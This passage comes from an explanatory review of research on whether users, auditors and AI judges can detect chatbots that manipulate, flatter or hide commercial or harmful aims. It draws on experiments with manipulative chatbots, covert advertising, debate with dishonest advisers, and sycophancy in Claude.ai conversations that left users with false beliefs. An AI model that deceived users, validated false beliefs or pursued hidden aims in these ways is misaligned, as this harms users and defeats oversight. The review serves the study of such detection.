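The researchers then gave four AI models each conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. They repeated the test after adding the participant's profile, which included age, income and personality scores. The last two columns of the table are for predictions made without the profile.

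| Model | Correlation with actual shift, without profile | Correlation with profile | Average size of error | Average direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 14.3 points | 1.3 points too low |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 16.6 points | 2.8 points too high |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 15.9 points | 2.1 points too high |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 15.6 points | 0.1 points too low |

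All of the correlations are well above chance, and the best accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's shifts. But simply predicting that nobody would change their mind gives an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o's error was only 1.4 points lower, and the other models did about as well or worse. The predictions could help an overseer rank conversations by their likely effect, but they give little information about how far a particular person moved. These are old models, and current ones might do better.

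On average, GPT-4o predicted that participants would end up agreeing with the statements slightly less than they did, while Llama and Gemini predicted that they would agree more. DeepSeek's average error was small enough to be due to chance. Shen and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's error as a sign that it overestimates how stable people's beliefs are. An average of signed errors is weak evidence for this, because a model that underestimated every rise and fall in agreement could still have an average error of zero.

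Llama was noticeably less accurate when the chatbot had a harmful incentive, because it overestimated the chatbot's effect. A human auditor could make the same mistake by assuming that harmful persuasion must have worked. The other three models were about equally accurate whether or not the chatbot was manipulative.

The conversation may also explain less of the correlations than it appears to. Someone whose first rating is 10 has far more room to move up than someone who starts at 90, and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle when people answer again. The models could have used the first rating to predict some of this movement. Shen and colleagues tested what the profile added to the predictions, but not what the conversation added.

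However, some of the recorded shifts were probably not changes of mind, since few people put a slider in exactly the same place twice. If half of the variance in the shifts were noise of this kind, even perfect estimates of each person's true change would correlate with the recorded shifts at only about 0.71.

Readers recognised what the chatbot was doing much more easily. Human annotators rated a small sample of the conversations for how far the chatbot had pursued a hidden incentive, and their ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 for the manipulative versions and 1.4 for the neutral ones. They were checking that the chatbot had followed its instructions, so they presumably knew what to look for.

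### What a count of tactics measures

The PUPPET data give little support for estimating a conversation's influence by counting the manipulative tactics in it. Among existing automated detectors, only the general persuasiveness rating mentioned earlier tracked the size of the belief shift, and its correlation was just 0.14. The comparison counts a shift in either direction as influence, even when the user moved away from the position the chatbot was promoting.

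Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the connection with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About two-thirds discussed their topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue for one side, and the rest read information cards that also favoured one side. An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency.

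The chatbot used manipulative cues in over three times as many replies when its instructions called for them as when it had only a covert goal, but its influence on participants was about the same. Among participants who started out neutral or on the chatbot's side, 56% moved at least halfway to full agreement when the chatbot had the manipulative instructions, and 55% did when it had only the goal. Among those who read the cards, 47% did.

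The manipulative instructions did make a difference in some of the other experiments. Of the people who initially preferred the supplement the chatbot argued against, 55% switched when the chatbot had those instructions and 41% when it had only the goal. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether more cues explain the result.

The kind of cue may matter more than the number of cues. In the policy conversations, participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had maligned other people or encouraged participants to distrust their surroundings. These results are exploratory, because the researchers ran many comparisons without adjusting for how many they ran.

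Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off. The chatbot may also have used these appeals after its other arguments failed, in which case a large number of cues would partly reflect the user's resistance. An overseer who sent reviewers to the chats with the most flagged tactics might then send them to the users who needed the least help.

Counting cues is also error-prone. The AI judge matched expert labels on 95% of a set of clear examples, but agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a harder set. These errors weaken any correlation between cues and influence, but they do not easily explain why two sets of instructions that produced such different rates of cues shifted people's policy views about equally often.

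An auditor who counts tactics is therefore measuring how the chatbot behaved, and needs other evidence to show which users were affected and how badly. The behaviour is still worth measuring. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning is a harm in itself, even if it fails, and a developer deciding whether to retrain a chatbot would want to know about failed attempts.

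In Dana's chat, for example, an auditor might count two compliments and the suggestion to start with half the money as tactics. But Dana may have been persuaded by the one false sentence about the fund's record, or by the assistant giving the savings account only half a sentence. No list of tactics would pick up that half-sentence, because nothing in it is manipulative on its own.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that a chatbot with a hidden aim can influence users without being given special strategies. In the study, 233 people discussed either three invented purchases or three invented emotional problems with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Each scenario had one sensible option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product that might not exist or a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.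 One group had a neutral assistant, a second had an assistant with the hidden aim of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third had an assistant with the same aim and a list of established manipulation strategies.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had only the hidden aim, 41.5% when it also had the list, and 12.8% when it was neutral. In the purchases, they switched about 60% of the time with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant here, 28.3% and 35.8%, both much lower.

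The list of strategies made no detectable difference to these choices, but tactics may still matter. The assistant without the list also had instructions to consider the user's weaknesses and choose a strategy before replying, so it probably found many of the same tactics by itself.

### Who notices a hidden aim

Every chatbot in the DeepMind experiments argued for one side, yet participants in the policy conversations tended to agree that it had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". Their average rating was 3.70 out of 5 when the chatbot had only a covert goal and 3.50 when it had the manipulative instructions. This is a small difference, about 0.16 standard deviations, even though the chatbot gave more than three times as many manipulative replies with those instructions. Ratings of helpfulness were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.24.

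Participants in the health conversations were more critical and rated the chatbot's balance at about 2.5. The chatbot was also least persuasive in these conversations. But participants also found it repetitive and less knowledgeable, which could explain its weak influence even if they suspected nothing.

A hidden commercial aim can be just as hard to recognise. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) told 179 participants that they were assessing a chatbot's personality. The researchers asked them to spend about two minutes on each of four tasks, such as writing a story or planning meals, and then three minutes using the chatbot freely. For about two-thirds of participants, the chatbot worked ads into its replies. Half of this group also saw a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained an ad.

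The chatbot advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average. Between 67% and 88% of the people in each advertising group noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and at most four clicked on it. The GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertising received the highest ratings for credibility and helpfulness.

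These users knew what an advertisement is, so they had persuasion knowledge, but little in the chat prompted them to apply it. An auditor reading one transcript would have much the same difficulty. The software picked a product at random from a list of ten that suited the topic, and a sensible recommendation reads the same whether or not somebody paid for it. An auditor who read hundreds of chats might notice the same brands recurring, but the best evidence would be in the company's advertising records.

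Sabour and colleagues did not ask their participants whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned signs of one when they gave feedback:

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and list of strategies | 28.9% | 9.7% |

In the purchasing decisions, every participant who mentioned an ulterior motive had used a manipulative assistant. Most people with a manipulative assistant mentioned no such motive, and more than three-quarters of them called it helpful. In signal detection terms, this pattern is consistent with a high threshold for reporting. In the emotional problems, there was no clear difference between the assistants. Asking participants directly about ulterior motives would probably have produced more suspicion in every group, including some false alarms.

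It is less clear whether noticing protected anyone. People mentioned ulterior motives more often with purchases than with emotional problems, but they also made more harmful choices with purchases. The assistant with the list of strategies drew about twice as many such remarks about purchases as the one without it, although the two influenced choices about equally. Each group had only about 40 people, however, so the difference in remarks could be due to chance. Comparing groups also cannot show whether the people who noticed were the ones who resisted, and the study's main results do not separate those who noticed from those who did not.

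In the advertising experiment, the label made people trust the chatbot less and feel less inclined to follow its suggestions. If the label had no effect on the half who missed it, its effect on those who saw it was about twice the average effect across all participants. The researchers relied on what people said they were inclined to do and did not measure what they bought.

The PUPPET data could provide a better test. Shen and colleagues asked every participant to rate how manipulative the chatbot had been, before revealing its hidden incentive, but their paper does not report the ratings. Comparing the ratings with the chatbot's instructions would show how well users detect a hidden aim, and the ratings of the neutral versions would give a false-alarm rate. Comparing the ratings with the belief shifts would show whether suspicious users changed their beliefs less.

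### Warnings during the conversation

Smith and colleagues used an interface called DISARM to point out manipulation to some users and see what changed. After the chatbot's third reply, these users see a notice in the middle of the screen that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag below each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlights the manipulative phrase and explains the tactic and the possible incentive behind it.

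All 488 participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden incentive, and 238 of them had the interface. Those without it moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points, which is the 78% reduction mentioned earlier. The difference equals half a standard deviation, and there was no sign that it depended on which of the eight topics people discussed.

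Several features of the experiment may have exaggerated the benefit. Smith and colleagues chose topics on which beliefs had shifted most in the PUPPET study, and steered participants to topics on which their initial belief and confidence were low. The tags came from the chatbot's own plan, which an outside company's warning system would not have. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also not want to admit that it changed their mind, so some of the reduction could be in what they reported rather than in what they believed.

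The experiment also tested the notice, the tags and the explanations together. The notice alone might have produced much of the effect by telling people to distrust the chatbot, in which case explaining individual tactics would add little.

The warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than their willingness to follow its advice. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions averaged 3.51 with the interface and 5.02 without it, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Willingness to act on at least some of its advice averaged 3.23 with the interface and 4.24 without it, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. Some people evidently recognised the manipulation and still thought the advice worth taking, which can be reasonable because a manipulative chatbot can still give useful advice.

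The timing of a warning also seems to matter. After the chat, the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden incentive and asked them to rate its advice again. People who had chatted without the warning interface lowered their ratings, but still rated the advice as more accurate than those who had seen the warnings during the chat (3.93 versus 3.15). This resembles Gilbert and Osborne's finding that reconsidering a first impression late corrected only part of the error. It is also a reason to be cautious about asking users to reassess a conversation afterwards, even when they know about the hidden incentive.

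No participant talked to an honest chatbot, so the effect of the warnings on trust in honest replies is unknown. The warned users rated the advice as more biased than the other users did (5.55 against 4.30), and the advice was in fact biased. But they might also have rated fair advice as more biased if the same warning had appeared beside it.

The closest evidence comes from four questions about AI assistants in general, which Smith and colleagues asked before the study and again after revealing the hidden incentive. Trust fell with or without the interface, which suggests that using a manipulative chatbot, or learning about it afterwards, was enough to lower trust. The warned users' answers fell significantly further on only one question, whether AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. Their rating dropped from 4.61 to 4.18, compared with 4.60 to 4.54 among the other users.

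That is a small drawback, but general attitudes don't reliably predict how someone will treat a particular honest reply. A proper test would show the interface with both honest and manipulative chatbots, and would sometimes tag an innocent reply by mistake, as a real detector would. Including mistaken tags matters because Smith and colleagues' own automatic detector barely agreed with human labels. If warnings are often wrong, users could learn to ignore them or to reject good advice.

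### Signs of influence in the user's messages

A transcript contains evidence in the user's messages as well as in the chatbot's tactics. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages that the warned users sent. About 40% showed no resistance. In 28%, users disputed the advice itself, for instance by questioning its logic or explaining why it didn't fit their circumstances. In another 24%, they tried to change how the chatbot was responding, often by asking for something more specific.

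Fewer than 5% of the users challenged the chatbot's motives, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them, even though they had a notice and a set of tags saying that it was. An auditor who waits for users to complain in the chat will therefore miss many who have good reason to be suspicious.

The user's messages also seem to indicate influence better than the chatbot's tactics do. People whose messages more often showed no resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's position, with a correlation of 0.28. People who more often challenged the chatbot's motives tended to change their beliefs less overall, but how often they did this was not reliably related to the direction of the change.

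| Evidence from the conversation | Source | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors of deception and manipulation | Shen and colleagues | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness | Shen and colleagues | 0.14 |
| Share of the user's messages without resistance | Smith and colleagues | 0.28 |
| AI prediction from the whole conversation and the first belief rating | Shen and colleagues | 0.38 to 0.46 |

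The rows are only roughly comparable. The top two measure the size of the shift in either direction, while the others take its direction into account. Smith and colleagues' figure comes only from people who had seen warnings. Their result is exploratory and does not show that arguing back protects anyone, because people who are hard to persuade may argue more and would have kept their opinions anyway.

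Even a correlation of 0.28 leaves more than 90% of the variation in belief shift unexplained. A user who types "ok thanks" may have accepted the advice, or stopped listening and wanted to end the conversation. The researchers could tell these users apart only because they had asked for belief ratings before and after the chat.

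## Questioners against transcript readers in Turing tests and AI debates

The best argument for relying on participants to detect manipulation is that only they can choose the next question. A participant who gets an evasive reply can press the point or set a trap, while a reader has only the answers to someone else's questions. The Turing test is a good place to look for this advantage because questioning is the whole task. A judge, known as the interrogator, chats by text with a hidden witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine.

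Spotting an AI that poses as a person is one form of deception detection, and the results may not carry over to flattery or slanted advice. An interrogator in a Turing test knows the one thing to find out, which is whether the other party is a person or an AI. Dana already knew she was talking to an AI and would have had to discover what it was trying to achieve.

### Reading someone else's interrogation

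In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell humans from chatbots by reading transcripts instead of asking the questions themselves, a setup they call a "displaced" Turing test. They took 500 transcripts from more than 6,000 live games that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had run for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Half of the witnesses were people, and the rest were chatbots based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Each of 109 students read 50 transcripts and judged whether each witness was a human or a chatbot. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same transcripts.

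The live interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time. The student readers were right 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing, and GPT-4 as a judge was right only 36.4% of the time. GPT-4 judged 34.8% of the real people to be human, but 70.9% of the transcripts from the most convincing GPT-4 witness. The student readers judged that witness to be human 78% of the time, and real people only 58.2% of the time. The witness had passed as human in about half of its live games in the sample.

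The 16-point gap may not be due to questioning alone, because the interrogators had come through social media while the readers were undergraduates earning course credit. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore repeated the experiment with both groups from the same student population. This time 111 students played 616 live games, most of the AI witnesses ran on GPT-4o, and 50 other students read the transcripts. The interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published test statistic is compatible with readers being anywhere from about 12 points worse to about 5 points better. Questioning may still help, but much of the original gap probably came from the choice of judges.

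Accuracy is also a poor measure here because 64% of the witnesses were machines, so someone who always answered "AI" would have been as accurate as the interrogators. The d' and c values below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge in the 2025 experiment | Machines called AI | People called AI | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 60% | 29% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
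| Student readers | 53% | 27% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o as reader | 25% | 8% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines, but the table suggests it was about as sensitive as the student readers and much less likely to label a witness an AI. These figures are rough because they combine ELIZA, which almost everyone identified as a machine, with GPT-4o witnesses that most readers took for people. Still, an overseer who looked only at accuracy would reject GPT-4o as a reader when it mainly needed a different threshold for labeling a witness an AI.

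Both experiments compare choosing one's own questions with reading someone else's. They don't measure the value of questioning, because the readers also saw the answers to the interrogators' questions. Reviewers of ordinary chats usually get less help than these readers did, since most users are not interrogating the assistant.

### Which questions exposed the machine

Rathi and her co-authors sorted the reasons judges gave for their verdicts but did not score the questions, so neither experiment shows which questions helped judges tell AIs from humans. In 2024, the most common reason for calling a witness an AI was that its responses seemed unnatural. Judges tended to call a witness human when its answers were plausible and its tone informal. A chatbot can imitate an informal tone if instructed to.

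The replication includes two wrong judgements made with complete confidence. In one, the judge decided that a human witness was an AI, partly because the judge thought nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner. In the other, the judge mistook GPT-4o for a person because it used texting abbreviations such as "hbu". The researchers suggest that interrogators may not have known which questions would best distinguish people from AIs.

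Some evidence suggests that people can learn to ask better questions. In the 2023 games, interrogators were more accurate if they knew more about language models or had played more games. However, *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later series of live tests found no consistent link between accuracy and either knowledge of language models or how often people used chatbots.

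In that later series, also by Jones and Bergen, the interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes and then picked the human. Most interrogators made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person steeped in internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona. In a 15-minute version, interrogators still picked GPT-5 with a persona 59% of the time.

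University students did slightly better than people recruited online, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. A student can invent a question about a local café and know whether the answer is right, but an outside reader can't judge the answer and may not even recognise the question as a test.

The format of the test also affects the result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions for a three-player game more closely, and only one of their participants mistook the language model for a person. They consider it premature to claim that such models have passed the test. Their result at least shows that interrogators can do better than they did in the five-minute games.

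Hager and colleagues gave 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games to newer AI models, which had to pick the human from the text alone. The live interrogators had been right about 54.6% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, about 89.4%. The persona hurt both Claude and the interrogators:

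| Judge | AI witness without a persona | AI witness with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as reader | 95.8% | 59.0% |

An AI that only read the transcripts clearly beat the people who had asked the questions. Its training may explain some of this lead, since it is newer than the chatbots it judged and may have learned from their output. Hager and colleagues also note that interrogators often try to trip up the witness, which may leave more clues in these transcripts than an unsuspecting conversation would. No group of humans read the transcripts, so the comparison is better evidence about AI auditors than about reading transcripts in general.

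AI judges do not always outperform people. In the live group discussions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people distinguished humans from AIs with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for AI examiners. The AI participants wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which may have made them easier to identify. For spoken dialogue, *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 72.8% accuracy for people and 62.8% for the best of nine AI judges.

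### Questioning an AI adviser

Experiments on AI advisers come closer to Dana's situation, because the judge knows the adviser is an AI and has to decide whether to believe it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The AI advisers could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked the genuine quotations. In "consultancy", a single adviser argued for one of two answers, and that answer was wrong half the time. In "debate", two advisers each argued for a different answer.

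The researchers ran an interactive and a static version of each format. Judges in the interactive version could put questions or comments to the advisers between rounds, while those in the static version only read a finished transcript. Across the two versions, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

Judges were equally accurate in interactive debates, where they took part, and in static ones. The researchers also found no significant difference between the interactive and static versions when they combined debate and consultancy. The number of advisers mattered much more. Judges were right about 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% with no adviser.

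A judge's questions may add little to a debate, because the opposing adviser already has a reason to expose a false claim or a missing quotation. Questions are more likely to help in consultancy, but static consultancy also included them: GPT-4-Turbo questioned the adviser, and the human judge read the exchange. The experiment therefore compared asking one's own questions with reading another questioner's, as the displaced Turing tests did.

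Judges often failed because their questioning did not draw out key evidence that an adviser arguing for the wrong answer had withheld. This happened in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong. The judge could then hardly tell an honest adviser who had no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who was hiding it. Excessive trust was a much rarer cause, at 14%.

One result suggests that persistent questioning helps. When AI models were the judges, more rounds of consultancy made them more accurate, and advisers arguing for wrong answers became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that the extra questions made the judges less deferential. But the extra rounds also brought more quotations, which would help someone who only read the transcript just as much.

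*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used similar stories, but its judges always took part, so it can't show whether taking part helps. It does show how much the result depends on the adviser. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges caught it 87% of the time. They also wrongly rejected 26% of its honest answers, which gives a d' of about 1.8. The researchers think judges caught GPT-4 in clumsy lies or got it to argue for the other side. Skilled human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled their questioners 40% of the time. In 52% of the human-adviser consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

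It is no longer safe to assume that models are as clumsy as GPT-4. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz for a reward chatted live with a persuader. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, it lowered participants' accuracy even though they could reply, and it was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to succeed. Claude's influence faded over repeated interactions. The experiment had no comparison group that only read the transcripts.

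*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. Judges chose an answer before and after seeing the advisers' arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser who answered questions left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. However, the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged debates, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat a single adviser, for both human and AI judges.

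None of these experiments shows that a judge who asks the questions is more accurate than one who only reads the answers. They provide stronger evidence for having a person or model challenge the adviser, whether or not the challenger also gives the verdict.

### When a participant's questions help

Questioners in these experiments have much of what they need to detect deception. Interrogators in a Turing test know that the witness may be a machine, and consultancy judges know that the adviser may be arguing for a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues also ranked their judges on a leaderboard, which gave the judges a reason to care about being right. Even so, judges often failed because they lacked questions that honest and dishonest people answer differently, the kind the Swedish police trainees had learned to ask.

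Questioning helps a participant who already suspects something, knows a good way to test that suspicion and wants to know the result. Someone enjoying a chatbot's praise for their business plan has little reason to check whether it would also praise a bad one, although some users do run such tests.

If Dana had asked whether the site earned a commission on the fund, a truthful answer would have revealed the hidden aim at once. A false denial would have helped only a reviewer who could check it against the site's contracts.

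Unlike someone reading a police interview, a chatbot reviewer with access to the same system can also reopen a copy of the conversation from any point and ask questions the user didn't. The copy may not answer as the original would have, particularly if the company has since changed the model or its instructions. The reviewer's questions would also come too late to stop Dana from moving the £4,000.

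## Claude users' ratings compared with automated transcript review

Outside experiments, most user reports that overseers receive are clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared these clicks with an automated reading of the same conversations. The conversations came from Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The automated reading served as an audit, but it covered a broader category than manipulation.

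### Disempowerment potential

The researchers define a situation as disempowering to the extent that people in it have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the wildlife they care about, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

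A transcript rarely shows what the user values or what they did after the conversation, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That control creates a risk even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

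Disempowerment potential overlaps with manipulation. The chatbots mostly created a risk of false beliefs through sycophancy, by validating what users already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. But a conversation can have disempowerment potential without any deception, flattery or hidden aim. For example, in one group of conversations in the action category, users asked for complete news articles to publish online and wanted them to be hard for AI detectors to recognise. Those chats may have misled the articles' readers, but not the users.

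### The classifier and its errors

The automated review had two main stages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed clearly technical, factual or malicious conversations. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors", such as how vulnerable or emotionally attached the user seemed. Under its instructions, repeatedly supporting a cancer patient's choice of coffee enemas over chemotherapy counted as moderate. Confirming over dozens of messages that a dead mother was giving instructions, including on money, counted as severe. Conversations rated moderate or severe were counted as flagged.

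To check the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74.3% of the time and was within one level 96.3% of the time. The second figure is easy to achieve on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". A one-level error can also change whether a conversation is flagged, since moderate ratings are flagged and mild ones are not. With only one labeller, the check doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

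The researchers ran the classifier on 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, of which 110,233 passed the first stage. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the 1,499,397 conversations, or about 1,140. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

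A reader who commented on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum post about the study, objected that false positives alone could exceed rates this low. The first stage reduces that risk because it filtered out most harmless conversations before they reached Opus. Even so, if Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to just 1% of the conversations it read, those errors would account for nearly all of the 1,140. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate of 1%. The first stage also produced false negatives. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have flagged.

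The prevalence figures are therefore rough, as the researchers acknowledge. Random errors matter less in a comparison of ratings between flagged and unflagged conversations, because they tend to shrink a real difference. Errors that depend on how the user reacted are more serious, because they could create a difference where none exists.

### How users rated flagged conversations

The ratings came from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. All three kinds of flagged conversations had higher thumbs-up rates than this.

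A thumbs-down performs worse than chance as a signal of disempowerment potential. Users gave a thumbs-down to fewer than 20.2% of the flagged conversations and to slightly more than 20.2% of the others, so the hit rate is lower than the false-alarm rate and d' is below zero. An overseer who reviewed only conversations with a thumbs-down would find fewer flagged ones than if they reviewed the same number of rated conversations chosen at random.

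The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so it does not arise simply because people rate sympathetic chats more kindly than broken code. But they compared flagged conversations from the whole period with a single baseline, and the thumbs-up rate rose from about 74% in late 2024 to about 83% between July and October 2025. Flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025, so more of them came from months when ratings were higher overall.

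If flagged conversations were three times as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would give them a thumbs-up rate of about 81.2%, 1.4 points above the baseline. A much larger gap would need another explanation.

The researchers also compared months to test whether users were drawn to disempowering conversations. In months when mental health conversations made up more of the rated sample, a larger share of them were flagged, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. This is weak evidence about what users want, because each correlation is based on about 14 monthly figures, and two things that rise steadily over a year will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

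### Regretted messages and adopted beliefs

The researchers also had the classifier look for signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. The table compares how often the classifier found such signs in December 2025 with how users in the ratings sample rated similar conversations.

| Apparent effect on the user | Signs in the conversation | Share of December conversations | Thumbs-up rate |
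|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a false belief | Saying they believed it, or acting on it | 0.048% | Above baseline |
| Took an action against their values | Regret that the user linked to the chatbot | 0.018% | Below baseline |
| Made a judgment against their values | Regret or resentment | None found | Below baseline |

The action people regretted was often sending a partner, relative or former partner a text that Claude had drafted or coached them through. They later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some reported that the message had led to a rejection or made a quarrel worse.

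The evidence does not support the broad claim in Anthropic's summary that users tend to rate conversations poorly when they seem to have acted on the chatbot's output. The classifier counted an action only if the user expressed regret about it and connected it to the chatbot, so it left out anyone who sent a drafted message and was pleased with the result. Everyone it counted had in effect already complained. Their low ratings show that the thumbs-down button can capture users' regret, but not how often following a chatbot's advice leads to regret.

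Most people who adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and their ratings were more favourable than average. Some came to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result.

The classifier did not require regret in these cases, so their contrast with the regretted messages is partly due to how the two categories were defined. Still, the favourable ratings are the study's best evidence that users' reports can miss serious harm. Someone who thinks a chatbot has helped them uncover a conspiracy has good reason to click thumbs-up. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for chatbots that serve users' long-term well-being, cites reports of similar cases in which relatives later read the conversations and described how the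 user had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the chatbot agreed.

The low ratings for distorted value judgments deserve little weight. The researchers found no examples in the December sample and could not find a confirmed one while developing the classifier, so nobody had checked that the classifier could detect this effect before it selected the rated conversations.

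Ratings also miss later regret, because a user who likes a draft may rate it before sending it and can register a change of mind only by returning to the conversation. In the invented savings case, Dana might have clicked thumbs-up on the evening she moved the £4,000. If she found out months later that the fund had lost money before, she would be more likely to complain to a friend than to reopen the chat. The researchers therefore treat their counts of actual distortion as probable minimums.

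### Whether users failed to notice

Sharma and colleagues reason that if users had noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, they should have given lower ratings. The favourable ratings are therefore evidence that users did not both notice and dislike it, but the ratings don't show whether users failed to notice what the chatbot was doing or noticed and liked it.

Many users wanted to hand over a decision. In one conversation that the researchers generated for a later test, a user has a report due at 5pm, hasn't eaten and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The researchers' AI grader classed only the first reply as disempowering. A tired user who preferred the first reply would have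 understood what the chatbot was doing. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and Anthropic stresses that users sought these outputs and were "not being passively manipulated".

Wanting to defer to the chatbot is a less convincing explanation for users' false beliefs. People may want a chatbot to confirm their suspicions, but few want to be wrong about whether someone is following them. Users are therefore more likely to have missed the problem when the chatbot distorted their beliefs, and to have chosen to defer when it made decisions or wrote messages.

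The classifier's design also favours high user ratings among flagged conversations. Its instructions described severe belief distortion as involving little or no pushback from the user, and generally treated objections as a reason to rate the distortion as less severe. The first stage could exclude a conversation as healthy use if the user questioned or corrected the chatbot. If Claude made the same dubious claim to two people and only one objected, the classifier was more likely to flag the conversation with the person who accepted it.

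This resembles a problem in Xu and colleagues' study, which gave outside raters only transcripts of deceptions that had worked. Users who noticed a problem and said so were less likely to be in the flagged group, so their ratings counted towards that group less often. Rating only the chatbot's side of each conversation would reduce the problem, although its replies also depend on whether the user objects.

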